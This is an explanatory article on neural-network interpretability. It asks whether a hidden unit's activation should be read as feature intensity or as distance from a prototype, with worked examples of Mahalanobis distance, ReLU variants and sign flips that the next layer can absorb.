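# Sign flips between layers: why a hidden unit's activation can be read as intensity or as distance

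## Hidden units and how their activations are usually read

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list from it for the next layer. The first list is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and the last is the network's output. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and each number they produce comes from one hidden unit, or neuron.

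To learn how a trained network arrives at its answers, researchers often start with single units. They check which inputs make a unit's activation large and conclude that the unit detects whatever those inputs have in common. This method is routine for both image networks and language models. But it rests on an assumption about sign, because the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight that can be negative.

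### From the input to the loss

A hidden unit computes its output in two steps. It first computes a weighted sum, z = w·x + b, by multiplying each entry of the input list x by its incoming weight in w, adding the products, and adding a constant b, called the bias. The result z is called the pre-activation. For example, a unit with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias −0.5 has a pre-activation of 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 on the input (1, 0.5).

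The second step applies an activation function f to z. The result, h = f(z), is the unit's activation, the number it passes on. Without this step, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Six activation functions matter for the sign question, and they differ most clearly when the pre-activation is negative.

| Activation function | Formula | Value at z = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 |
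| Absolute value | \|z\| | 1 |
| tanh | (exp(z) − exp(−z)) / (exp(z) + exp(−z)) | −0.76 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) | 0.27 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z | −0.16 |
| SiLU | z · sigmoid(z) | −0.27 |

ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. GELU and SiLU, both common in language models, are smooth variants of ReLU that can output small negative values.

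The next layer multiplies h by an outgoing weight v. The last layer applies no activation function and outputs one weighted sum, called a logit, for each possible answer. Each logit corresponds to a class such as "dog" in an image classifier, or to a possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on interpreting image networks, describes the logits as the evidence for each class.

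Softmax turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the unit above uses ReLU, so h = 1, and feeds two logits, "dog" with outgoing weight 3 and "car" with outgoing weight −2. If nothing else contributes, the logits are 3 and −2, and the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. It is about 0.007 if the photograph shows a dog and about 5 if it shows a car.

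Training changes the weights and biases in small steps that lower this loss over many labelled examples. Each step pushes the correct logit up and the others down, so a large logit means "this class" by construction. Oursland (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, lists the cross-entropy loss as one place where deep learning builds in the idea that larger means more. The loss does not directly push a hidden unit's activation up or down, because it depends on that activation only through the unit's outgoing weights. With weights of 3 and −2, increasing h reduces the loss on a photograph of a dog, whereas with weights of −3 and 2, decreasing h reduces it.

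### Naming a unit after its strongest inputs

People usually interpret a hidden unit by finding the inputs that activate it most and naming what they share. If those inputs are all photographs that show dogs, the unit is called a dog neuron. The idea behind this is older than trained networks. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modelled the nerve cell as an all-or-none device that fires when enough of its excitatory synapses are active at once, unless an inhibitory synapse is active. They took a neuron's response to be "factually equivalent to a proposition which proposed its adequate stimulus", so that firing stands for the statement that the stimulus is present.

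One of McCulloch and Pitts's own examples complicates this reading. They drew a net for the illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment. The heat neuron fires if the cold receptor was active three time steps earlier and inactive two steps earlier. The receptor's firing means "cold" throughout, but one of its two routes toward the heat neuron runs through an inhibitory synapse, and on that route the receptor's inactivity counts in favour of heat.

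In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) proposed an early learning machine as a model of the brain. The perceptron's association units add up excitatory and inhibitory impulses and fire when the sum reaches a threshold, so inhibition no longer has an absolute veto. In the simplest version of the learning rule, each active cell gains "value", which makes its later impulses more effective, and inactive cells gain nothing.

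*Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2024) traces the view that larger activations indicate stronger feature presence, which it calls the intensity metric, to the work of McCulloch and Pitts and of Rosenblatt. The connection is looser than this suggests. McCulloch and Pitts's units either fired or did not, and Rosenblatt mentioned units with a graded response but set them aside. This view needs activations that vary by degree, as those of sigmoid and ReLU units do.

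Neuroscience supplied a method to go with the idea. Physiologists characterise a cell by its preferred stimuli, the ones that make it fire most, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, present the search for a unit's strongest inputs as the same procedure carried over to artificial networks. The version for deep networks goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They described two ways to go about it. One is to run the available data through the network and keep the inputs with the highest activations, which leaves the researcher to decide how many to keep and what they have in common. The other is to synthesise an input by solving

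x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

that is, to find the input of fixed overall size ρ on which the unit's value is largest. Without the limit on size one could often raise the value for ever just by scaling the input up.

Erhan and colleagues maximised the pre-activation rather than the activation. For a sigmoid unit the choice doesn't affect the result, because the sigmoid always increases and so both quantities peak at the same input. With absolute value the choice would matter, because the largest activation can come from the most negative pre-activation. For a unit in the first layer, the maximising input x* is proportional to the incoming weights w. By the same algebra, the input of size ρ that gives the lowest pre-activation is x* with every sign reversed.

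Finding the input that maximizes a deeper unit's value requires a numerical search. Erhan and colleagues started from random noise and repeatedly changed the input in the direction that raised the unit's value. They ran this search from nine random starting points per unit, in networks trained on handwritten digits or small patches of natural images. Most runs ended at roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a third-layer unit is a complicated function of its input and could have had many separate peaks. When they fed each pattern back into the network, it activated mainly the unit it came from. Together, these results are good evidence that a unit's maximum is stable and distinctive. The search for maxima does not show which inputs produce low values.

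*Feature Visualization* applied the method to GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, and showed how easily a single image can mislead. The image synthesised for one unit appeared to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. Photographs from the dataset supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The article mentions negative activations only as an extra, saying that optimisation generally gives one extremely positive example, "and if we're creative, a very negative example as well".

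Researchers studying language models now use a language model to name what the inputs share. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 the text excerpts that activated a neuron most and asked for a short explanation. Using only that explanation, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of new excerpts, and the score measured how closely its predictions matched the real activations. The OpenAI team released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, of which just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), calls this method the seminal approach and lists several later ones that extend it.

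*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough of these efforts, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about five cents each. On a sample that people had also annotated, the automatic descriptions scored slightly better than the human ones, 0.61 against 0.55. Llama's neurons are gated units, whose activation is a product of two terms and can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Choi and colleagues collected both the most positive and the most negative excerpts for each neuron. One neuron had phrases such as "eastern sierra" and "east coast" at its positive end, and Portland and Puget Sound at its negative end. The negative end thus gets its own meaning, but at either end, an activation further from zero is still read as the thing being more strongly present.

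Work from 2026 follows the same pattern. *NeuronScope* (2026) and *ADAG* (2026) instruct a language model to describe the features of text that cause a neuron "to strongly activate". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) includes a test in which a model receives ten excerpts, each of which strongly activated some neuron, and must pick the five that strongly activated the neuron with a given description.

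### What the practice takes for granted

All of these methods assume that a high activation means the feature is present. Most also assume that a low activation means it is absent. The second assumption is explicit in an evaluation prompt from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026). Given a neuron's description, a language model must write some sentences that should activate the neuron strongly and others that should not, and the latter must "have nothing to do with the interpretation". A unit whose activation shrinks as the input gets closer to some ideal case would fail this test even if its description were correct, because sentences about its feature would produce low activations and unrelated sentences would produce high ones.

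Interpretability researchers have criticised the habit before, mostly on other grounds. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's influence the top inputs account for. They set one unit at a time to zero in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in a standard test set. The 15 images that activate a unit most, the only ones that one popular description method uses, accounted for 0.258% of the unit's total effect on average. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

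The top 15 images still mattered almost nine times as much per image as the average, so looking at them does identify unusually important inputs, but it misses most of what a unit does. For example, one unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng instead predict the activation over its whole range from a short weighted list of concepts. Their results concern how much of the range a description covers, but don't establish whether a unit's value rises or falls as the input approaches the feature the unit has learned.

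That requires looking at the next layer, which some recent methods do in part. *ADAG* uses a second prompt about a neuron's effects, with scores from −10 to 10 for how strongly the neuron suppresses or promotes each possible next token. *Circuit Insights* (2025) has a language model write one description covering both the tokens that activate a neuron and the tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. Neither step explains what a suppressing effect implies about the meaning of the activation itself.

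The unit with activation 1 and an outgoing weight of −2 to the "car" logit can be read in two ways. It may have detected fur, which counts against cars, or its activation may measure how far the photograph is from a typical car. Either way, the unit contributes −2 to the logit, so this contribution doesn't show whether a high activation means that a feature is present. Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, points out that the weights of later layers can apply their own negation, which obscures which kind of quantity a hidden unit computes.

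## Intensity and distance as two readings of one number

Both readings are claims about the order of a unit's activations h(x). On the intensity reading, h(x₁) > h(x₂) means that the unit's feature is more strongly present in x₁ than in x₂. On the distance reading, the same inequality means that x₁ is further than x₂ from a prototype, which is an input or set of inputs that counts as the ideal case of the feature.

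A ReLU unit's activation cannot go below zero but has no upper limit. Its best value is zero if we read it as a distance, whereas higher values are better if we read it as an intensity, and there may always be an input that scores higher.

"Prototype" has several meanings in the literature. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, require a prototype to be very close or identical to a training example. They note that other work allows averages of several examples, which need not resemble any real input. Oursland, who contrasted the two readings in October 2024, uses the term for the mean of a cluster of inputs.

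### From a statistical distance to a hidden unit

His argument starts from a cluster with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each input coordinate varies across the cluster and how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The Mahalanobis distance of an input x from the mean is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the center of a cluster in standard deviations. A step in a direction where the cluster is wide counts for less than an equally long step in a direction where it is narrow.

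Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, its eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances of the cluster along those directions. Rewriting Σ⁻¹ in terms of them splits the distance into one term per direction:

D(x)² = (v₁·(x − μ))² / λ₁ + … + (v_d·(x − μ))² / λ_d.

Each term is the squared number of standard deviations by which x departs from the mean along one eigenvector. The square root of a single term is

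Dᵢ(x) = |λᵢ^(−1/2) vᵢ·(x − μ)|.

Setting w = λᵢ^(−1/2) vᵢ and b = −λᵢ^(−1/2) vᵢ·μ and multiplying out gives Dᵢ(x) = |w·x + b|, a hidden unit with absolute value as its activation function. The October 2024 paper mistakenly prints |Wx − b| with this same b. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025) has the correct plus sign.

Suppose a cluster of two-number inputs has mean (2, 1) and eigenvectors (0.6, 0.8), with variance 4, and (0.8, −0.6), with variance 1. The first direction gives a unit with weights (0.3, 0.4) and bias −1, and the second gives a unit with weights (0.8, −0.6) and bias −1. For the input (2.4, 8.2), the pre-activations are 3 and −4, and the activations are their absolute values, 3 and 4. The input therefore lies three standard deviations from the mean along the first direction and four along the second, and its Mahalanobis distance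 is √(9 + 16) = 5.

A layer made of these two units outputs the 3 and the 4 but not the 5, because it doesn't square them, add the squares and take the square root. Oursland argues that it doesn't have to, since the next layer can work with the separate components. If the next layer adds the two activations, it gets 7, which is the distance along the cluster's axes rather than the straight-line distance of 5. Like the straight-line distance, this sum is zero only at the mean.

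### The ReLU version

Few networks use absolute value. To carry the argument over to ReLU, Oursland reverses the sign of the pre-activation and adds a margin δ, which is half the width of the cluster along the chosen direction:

h = max(0, −w·x − b + δ).

The table compares the two versions for the first unit above, with δ = 2. The column z holds the original pre-activation, w·x + b.

| Position of the input | z | Absolute value | ReLU version |
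|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the cluster on one side | −3 | 3 | 5 |
| Edge of the cluster | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Opposite edge | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Beyond the cluster on the other side | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The ReLU version keeps the direction of the weights and, within the cluster, the order and spacing of inputs along that direction. But the mean now has an activation of 2, in the middle of the cluster's range, so the prototype has neither the lowest nor the highest activation. Inputs equally far from the mean on opposite sides get different values, and all inputs beyond one edge get zero. Oursland calls the two versions functionally comparable because later layers can adapt to either range. That is a reasonable description of what later layers can use, but it fails for the single unit read on its own, because the ReLU activation gives a position along a line, cut off at one end, rather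 than a distance from the mean.

Two ReLU units together recover the absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Oursland relies on this identity in his February 2025 paper. The sum of the two outputs represents the distance, while each unit alone outputs zero for every input on one side of the mean.

Oursland noted in 2024 that distances fit badly with sparse output layers, in which most units output zero. If zero means a perfect match, most units in such a layer would match perfectly at once.

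### How near is "near the prototype"?

Even with absolute value, a low activation means only that the input is close to the mean along one direction. The first unit in the example outputs zero everywhere on the line 0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂ = 1. The input (10, −5) is on that line, yet it is ten standard deviations from the mean along the second direction. With d inputs, the zero set is a hyperplane of d − 1 dimensions. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 inputs, so the zero set of a first-layer unit has 783 dimensions. To single out the mean, the network needs as many independent units as there are inputs, all at zero together.

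By his February 2025 paper, Oursland was treating points on the hyperplane as the prototypes. He acknowledged that they may not look alike to a person and that recovering them becomes intractable as the number of dimensions grows. This leaves the word "prototype" with little meaning, because every linear unit with non-zero weights has such a hyperplane, whether or not training has placed it through a cluster. In the same paper he designed a layer called OffsetL2, whose units compute a weighted distance to a single learned point, which is a prototype in the stricter sense.

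The directions are also not unique. Whitening divides by the standard deviation along each eigenvector, which makes the cluster round, with variance 1 in every direction. A round cluster keeps its shape under any rotation, so the rotated coordinates are whitened too. In the example, the whitened coordinates of the input are (3, −4), and a rotation by about 53 degrees turns them into (−1.4, −4.8). The full distance is still 5, but the two activations change from 3 and 4 to 1.4 and 4.8. The units that compute the new activations have weights (0.82, −0.24) and (0.24, −0.68), which are not perpendicular.

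Oursland concludes that a network that estimates Mahalanobis distances is unlikely to learn the eigenvectors, although its hyperplanes should still pass through the mean. He suggests that constraining the weight vectors to be perpendicular would push training toward the eigenvectors. Without that constraint, the cluster determines the total distance but not how much of it each unit contributes, which matters for anyone trying to interpret units individually.

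Dividing any linear unit's pre-activation by the length of w gives the signed distance from the input to the unit's hyperplane. For the first unit, the length of w is 0.5, so a pre-activation of 3 corresponds to a distance of 6 in the units of the input. This doesn't support the distance reading, because the same formula applies to units whose activations are read as intensity. The activation of a ReLU unit that responds to dog fur is proportional to the distance from the boundary between fur and everything else, and a larger activation still means more fur.

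The distance reading also requires the feature to lie at the zero end. Arithmetic can't establish that, as Oursland acknowledged in 2025: "The computation is unchanged in either reading".

### Turning a distance into an intensity

Any decreasing function turns a distance d into an intensity. The simplest is K − d, where K is a constant, which the next layer can compute with a negative weight and a bias. Another is exp(−d²), which is 1 at the prototype and approaches 0 far away. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) describes a third, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), which the image classifier ProtoPNet uses. The small constant ε keeps the value finite at d = 0.

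| Distance d | K − d, with K = 3 | exp(−d²) | ProtoPNet's formula, with ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 9.21 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |

All three rank inputs in the same order, from best match to worst. They differ in how sharply they separate close matches from distant ones, which affects training. At d = 3 the slope of exp(−d²) is about −0.0007, so an input that far away hardly changes the unit's weights. Oursland mentions this risk of vanishing gradients and proposes ReLU(K − |z|) as an approximation, a straight-sided peak that falls to zero at distance K.

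The density of a Gaussian at Mahalanobis distance D from its mean is proportional to exp(−D²/2), so the squared distance is minus twice the logarithm of the density, plus a constant. Oursland (2025) uses this relationship to treat logits as negative distances, which softmax then turns into probabilities.

Radial basis function networks measure distance by design. Each of their hidden units computes

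h = exp(−γ‖x − c‖²),

where c is a learned or chosen centre and γ sets how quickly the activation fades. Inputs with equal activations form a sphere around c, not a hyperplane, so "near the prototype" means near in every direction. And yet the unit's output is an intensity, because it is largest at the centre. Measuring a distance and signalling a match by a small activation are thus separate properties, and a unit can have the first without the second.

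The network of Li and colleagues encodes an image of a handwritten digit as 40 numbers. Each of its 15 prototype units outputs the squared distance between this code and a learned prototype, and a final layer turns the distances into logits using unconstrained, learned weights. For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight went to the digit that the prototype resembled. The unit whose prototype looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 to the logit for 8, so a large distance is strong evidence against that digit. Its weight to the logit for 1 is +7.77, so the same activation can be read as a distance for 8 and as positive evidence for 1.

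The exception was a prototype that looks like a 2 but has its most negative weights to 7 and 8. Li and colleagues interpreted it as shared among the three digits because its shape resembles a 7 with its tail hidden and an 8 with two of its ends joined. The network classified 99.22% of test images correctly, compared with 99.24% when an ordinary layer replaced the prototype units, so using distances barely reduced accuracy on this task.

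More recently, *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) built a single-layer model to compute distances and found that its learned features were also digit prototypes. Both results show that training can make good use of distance units when the design or the objective requires them, but they don't show whether the units of an ordinary network are better read as intensities or distances.

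### Intensity as distance from everything else

In November 2024, Oursland proposed that a unit's apparent intensity for class a is really a distance from everything that is not a. He put this in logical form in his February 2025 paper. If the classes are a, b and c, then "a" is equivalent to "not b and not c". Geometrically, the hyperplane of the output unit for a would pass near the centres of the other classes, which he calls "anti-centers". The unit's value would be large for members of a because they lie far from those centres.

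The intensity and distance readings are equivalent only if every input belongs to one of the known classes. A photograph of a car is far from every digit other than 3, but it is not a 3 either. If a classifier's score for each class measures distance from the other classes, inputs unlike any of the classes should get high scores.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by an ever larger factor makes a ReLU classifier's softmax probability for some class approach 1. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. The growing input eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate, so the logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by an ever larger margin. The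 theorem assumes only that no two classes have identical weights in any region. In a radial basis function network, all hidden activations instead fade to zero far from the data, and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

This fits Oursland's proposal loosely, but it fits an ordinary intensity that grows without limit just as well. It is also evidence against the most literal version of the proposal. Suppose the logit for each of a, b and c were the straight-line distance to the nearest centre of another class. Far from the data, the distances to all the centres grow at the same rate, so the gaps between the logits stay bounded and no probability approaches 1. Distances to hyperplanes can grow at different rates, which avoids this problem, but any linear unit measures that kind of distance.

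The theorem has limited reach in practice because pixel values have a fixed range and can't grow indefinitely. For digits known to belong to one of ten classes, "a" and "none of the others" are equivalent, so the choice between the two descriptions doesn't affect the predictions.

### Does intensity have a statistical definition?

Oursland prefers distances because they have a clear statistical meaning. In November 2024 he complained that nobody had defined intensity precisely, and that he could find no statistical measure of it that a linear equation expresses. He wrote that an intensity would seem to require a mirror image of the principal component, with "an antivector, antivalue, and an unmean", and he doubted that such things exist. If he were right, the distance reading would have an advantage that the arithmetic alone does not give it.

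Statistics does have such a measure, the log-likelihood ratio. It is the logarithm of how many times more probable an input is under one hypothesis than under another. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) states the classical case: for two Gaussian classes with means m₁ and m₋₁ and the same covariance Γ, the optimal score for telling them apart is linear plus a constant, with weights w = Γ⁻¹(m₁ − m₋₁). To see why, write the log-likelihood ratio of class A to class B in terms of Mahalanobis distances:

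log (p(x | A) / p(x | B)) = ½ D_B(x)² − ½ D_A(x)².

Both squared distances contain the same quadratic term in x, so it cancels and leaves w·x + b.

Let the cluster from the earlier example be class B, and add an equally common class A with the same covariance and mean (4.4, 4.2). The score for A against B is then 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 4. The input (2.4, 8.2) has squared distance 25 from B and 17 from A, so its score is 4, and it is about 55 times more probable under A. A larger score means more evidence for A, so the score is an intensity in an exact sense. The weights of this evidence unit, (0.6, 0.8), point in the same direction as those of the earlier distance unit, (0.3, 0.4). Apart from scale and the absolute value, the units differ in that the distance unit is zero at the mean of B, while the evidence unit is zero halfway between the two means.

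This intensity is still made of distances, but a difference between two squared distances is not itself a distance. It can be negative, has no lowest value, and discards how far the input is from both classes. The example input is 5 standard deviations from B and 4.1 from A, so it is a poor example of either class, but the classifier assigns it to A with a probability of 98%.

The same algebra works for any number of classes. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) gives the weights and biases with which a softmax layer reproduces the class probabilities of Gaussian clusters that share a covariance. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) does this for plain squared distances to a prototype c, where the weights are 2c and the bias is −c·c. Such a layer is both a linear evidence classifier and a nearest-prototype classifier, but it loses the absolute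 distance. Because softmax confidence can be high for abnormal inputs, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) restores that distance by scoring an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest class.

Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, extends the idea of evidence to hidden units. A feature with value φ contributes βφ + α to a class, which is evidence for the class if positive and against it if negative. In a model that predicts heart attacks from age and cholesterol, an age above about 50 is evidence for a heart attack and a lower age is evidence against one. Denœux also trained a small ReLU network on three artificial classes and examined a unit in its last hidden layer. Small outputs from this unit supported the first class, and large outputs supported the other two. A low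 activation can therefore be evidence for a class without being a distance, although a distance reading might also fit this unit, because the first class was a tight cluster in the middle of the wider second one.

This definition of intensity is incomplete because training determines the sum of the constants α over all features but not their individual values. The network's predictions therefore don't fix the point at which a unit's evidence changes from against a class to for it. With three or more classes, even the sign of β is undetermined, because adding the same number to a unit's weights for every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Denœux settles both by a convention, choosing the values that minimize the total squared evidence.

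Intensity can thus have a precise statistical meaning, but only as evidence for one hypothesis relative to another. Training labels provide those hypotheses for the output layer but not for a hidden unit. They also don't specify a cluster mean from which to measure the hidden unit's distance.

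## How the next layer undoes a sign flip

The next layer can undo a change of sign in a unit's activation because, for any outgoing weight v and any activation h,

v·h = (−v)·(−h).

For example, the unit from the first section adds 3 to the "dog" logit and −2 to the "car" logit. If its activation is −1 instead of 1, and its outgoing weights are −3 and 2 instead of 3 and −2, it adds the same amounts.

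The same works for any selection of units in a layer. Let h now be the list of the layer's activations and V the matrix of outgoing weights, with one column per hidden unit. Let D be a diagonal matrix with −1 for each unit we flip and +1 for each unit we leave alone. Multiplying by D twice changes nothing, so

V h = (V D)(D h).

Here D h is the list of activations with the chosen signs reversed, and V D is the weight matrix with the signs of the matching columns reversed. A layer of ten units has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible choices of D, and therefore 1,024 equivalent ways to write its activations.

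Oursland remarked briefly in October 2024 that later layers can apply their own negation. This matters for interpretation because negation converts a distance into an intensity and vice versa.

### A unit with one input

Suppose a unit computes h = |x − 2| from a single input x, so its prototype is x = 2. The next layer computes the score s = 3 − h, with an outgoing weight of −1 and a bias of 3. Replacing the unit's output with g = −|x − 2| and changing the outgoing weight to +1 gives the same score, s = 3 + g.

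| Input x | h = \|x − 2\| | s = 3 − h | g = −\|x − 2\| | s = 3 + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The scores are identical for every input. But a researcher who names the unit after the input that activates it most would choose x = 5 when looking at h and x = 2, the prototype, when looking at g.

That highest activation is zero, which many people would take to mean the unit is inactive. Searching for the largest value would find the prototype under g, but searching for values far from zero would miss it under both labels.

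### What the bias does

To get a unit that peaks at the prototype with a positive value, we can replace h with k = K − h, where K is a constant. Substituting h = K − k into the score gives

s = 3 − h = k + (3 − K).

The outgoing weight changes sign as before, and the bias changes from 3 to 3 − K. With K = 3, the new bias is zero and the activations equal the scores: 1, 3 and 0. With K = 5, the activations are 3, 5 and 2, and the new bias of −2 gives the same scores.

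*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) gives the general rule for a layer with weights W and bias b. If its input is γx + δ1, where 1 is a list of ones, then

W(γx + δ1) + b = W′x + b′, with W′ = γW and b′ = δW1 + b.

Setting γ = −1 and δ = K gives the case above. Each unit in the next layer needs its own bias correction, equal to K times the sum of its weights from the shifted units. For the unit that feeds "dog" and "car", replacing h with 1 − h requires raising the bias of the "dog" logit by 3 and lowering that of the "car" logit by 2.

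A next layer without a bias can still absorb a negation, but it generally can't absorb the shift unless another hidden unit has a constant, non-zero activation, in which case that unit's outgoing weights can act as a bias. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) includes such "constant neurons" in its catalogue of ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. In February 2025, Oursland left the bias out of the last linear layer of his main test networks so that they couldn't learn the opposite representation by flipping their weights and then shifting the values back above zero.

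Weights and biases can undo only straight-line conversions. If the unit computed exp(−h²) instead, its activations at x = 0, 2 and 5 would be 0.018, 1 and 0.0001. A weight of 3 and a bias of zero would give about the right scores at x = 2 and x = 5, but 0.05 instead of 1 at x = 0. No other weight and bias would match all three scores. So exp(−h²) and 3 − h are not interchangeable, even though they rank inputs in the same order.

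### Three claims about flipping a sign

"The sign could just as well be the other way round" can mean three different things:

- Negating an activation after the unit has computed it can always be absorbed.
- Negating a unit's incoming weights and bias can be absorbed within the same architecture, but only for some activation functions.
- Training could have found a different network that uses the opposite convention.

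The example with h and g illustrates only the claim about activations. It is easy to take it as support for the other two.

### Negating the activation

Negating an activation is a change of coordinates, like recording a diver's position as a negative height instead of a positive depth. The unit's incoming weights and the calculation that leads to h stay the same.

The next layer can undo any invertible linear change to the activations, including a sign flip or a rotation, because V h = (V M⁻¹)(M h) for any invertible matrix M. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a transformer language model with 200 million parameters. They applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. On average, the loss rose very slightly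 from about 3.02, by much less than it varies between training runs with different random starting weights. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to rotate a language model's activations so that 4-bit numbers can represent them, with neighbouring weights cancelling the rotation.

The word "always" in this claim assumes that weights multiply the activation directly and that everything using it is adjusted for the flip. Some networks normalise the list of activations first. RMSNorm divides the list by its root mean square, which doesn't depend on signs, so a flip passes through unchanged. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which a flip can change. For example, it turns (2, 0) into (1, −1). If we flip the first entry beforehand, it turns (−2, 0) into (−1, 1), and flipping the first entry back gives (1, 1) instead of (1, −1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*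 (2026) describes how to avoid this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, leaving only an RMSNorm.

Many measures of similarity between two networks' internal representations also cannot detect sign flips, because they depend only on the dot products h(x₁)·h(x₂) between the lists of activations for pairs of inputs. Reversing a unit's sign for all inputs leaves these products unchanged, so two networks can match perfectly on such a measure even if their units have opposite signs.

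A researcher can therefore report −h instead of h and still describe the network correctly, as long as they also flip the signs of the outgoing weights. Both versions describe the same computation. In each version of the example, the unit responds to how far x is from 2, and the score falls as that distance grows.

### Negating the incoming weights

Here the flip happens before the activation function. Changing w and b to −w and −b changes the pre-activation from z to −z, so the unit outputs f(−z) instead of f(z). The next layer has to recover f(z) from f(−z), and whether it can do so depends on f.

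For tanh, f(−z) = −f(z), so negating the outgoing weight restores the original contribution. For ReLU, pre-activations of 1 and 2 give activations of 1 and 2, but after the flip both give zero. No outgoing weight can turn those zeros back into 1 and 2. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar note in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) that reversing ReLU units requires a compensating change in other units, which act linearly.

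The example unit uses absolute value, so negating its incoming weight and bias gives |2 − x|, which is still h. This flip needs no compensation, but it doesn't produce g. No absolute-value unit can output −2, so g would require a different activation function, −|z|. Changing the incoming weights therefore can never turn h into g, though relabelling always can.

Where a network has no activation function between two matrices, the two kinds of flip coincide: reversing a coordinate is both a relabelling and a change of weights within the same architecture. For example, an attention layer in a transformer multiplies its input by a value matrix, takes weighted averages across tokens, and multiplies the results by an output matrix. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that a change to the output matrix can undo any invertible change to the value coordinates, including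 a sign flip, so the layer's function determines only the product of the two matrices.

Negating a unit's incoming weights is a parameter symmetry when the next layer can absorb the change. The two sets of weights then give the same output for every input, so they have the same loss on any dataset and the data can't favour either sign. If the initial weights are as likely to be positive as negative, a trained tanh unit is equally likely to have either orientation. Its sign depends on the random starting point, so a researcher can't learn anything about the task from it.

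### A different trained network

The claim about training concerns networks that do different computations, not two descriptions of the same network. We can add a second hidden layer to the example, with one unit that computes ReLU(3 − |x − 2|), and use its activation as the score. The scores at x = 0, 2 and 5 are still 1, 3 and 0, and this unit does peak at the prototype. But the two networks are not equivalent, because at x = 7 the original gives −2 and the new one gives 0.

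If all the training inputs lie between −1 and 5, both networks have the same training loss. The architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser determine which one training produces. The architecture can rule one out. An absolute-value unit that reads x directly has the form |wx + b|, which has a lowest point but no peak, so it can't have its highest activation at x = 2.

Training does find different solutions to the same task. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. From random starting weights, gradient descent arrived at six distinct networks, which formed two families that compute different functions. Two formulas show how this can happen:

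ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Both formulas give the right answer for all four binary inputs, but at (0.5, 0.5) the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. The units in the first formula measure the difference between the inputs, and those in the second measure their sum. This supports the idea that one task allows several internal solutions. It is weaker support for the claim about opposite conventions, because the two formulas don't use intensity and distance versions of the same feature.

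### What a flip does to training

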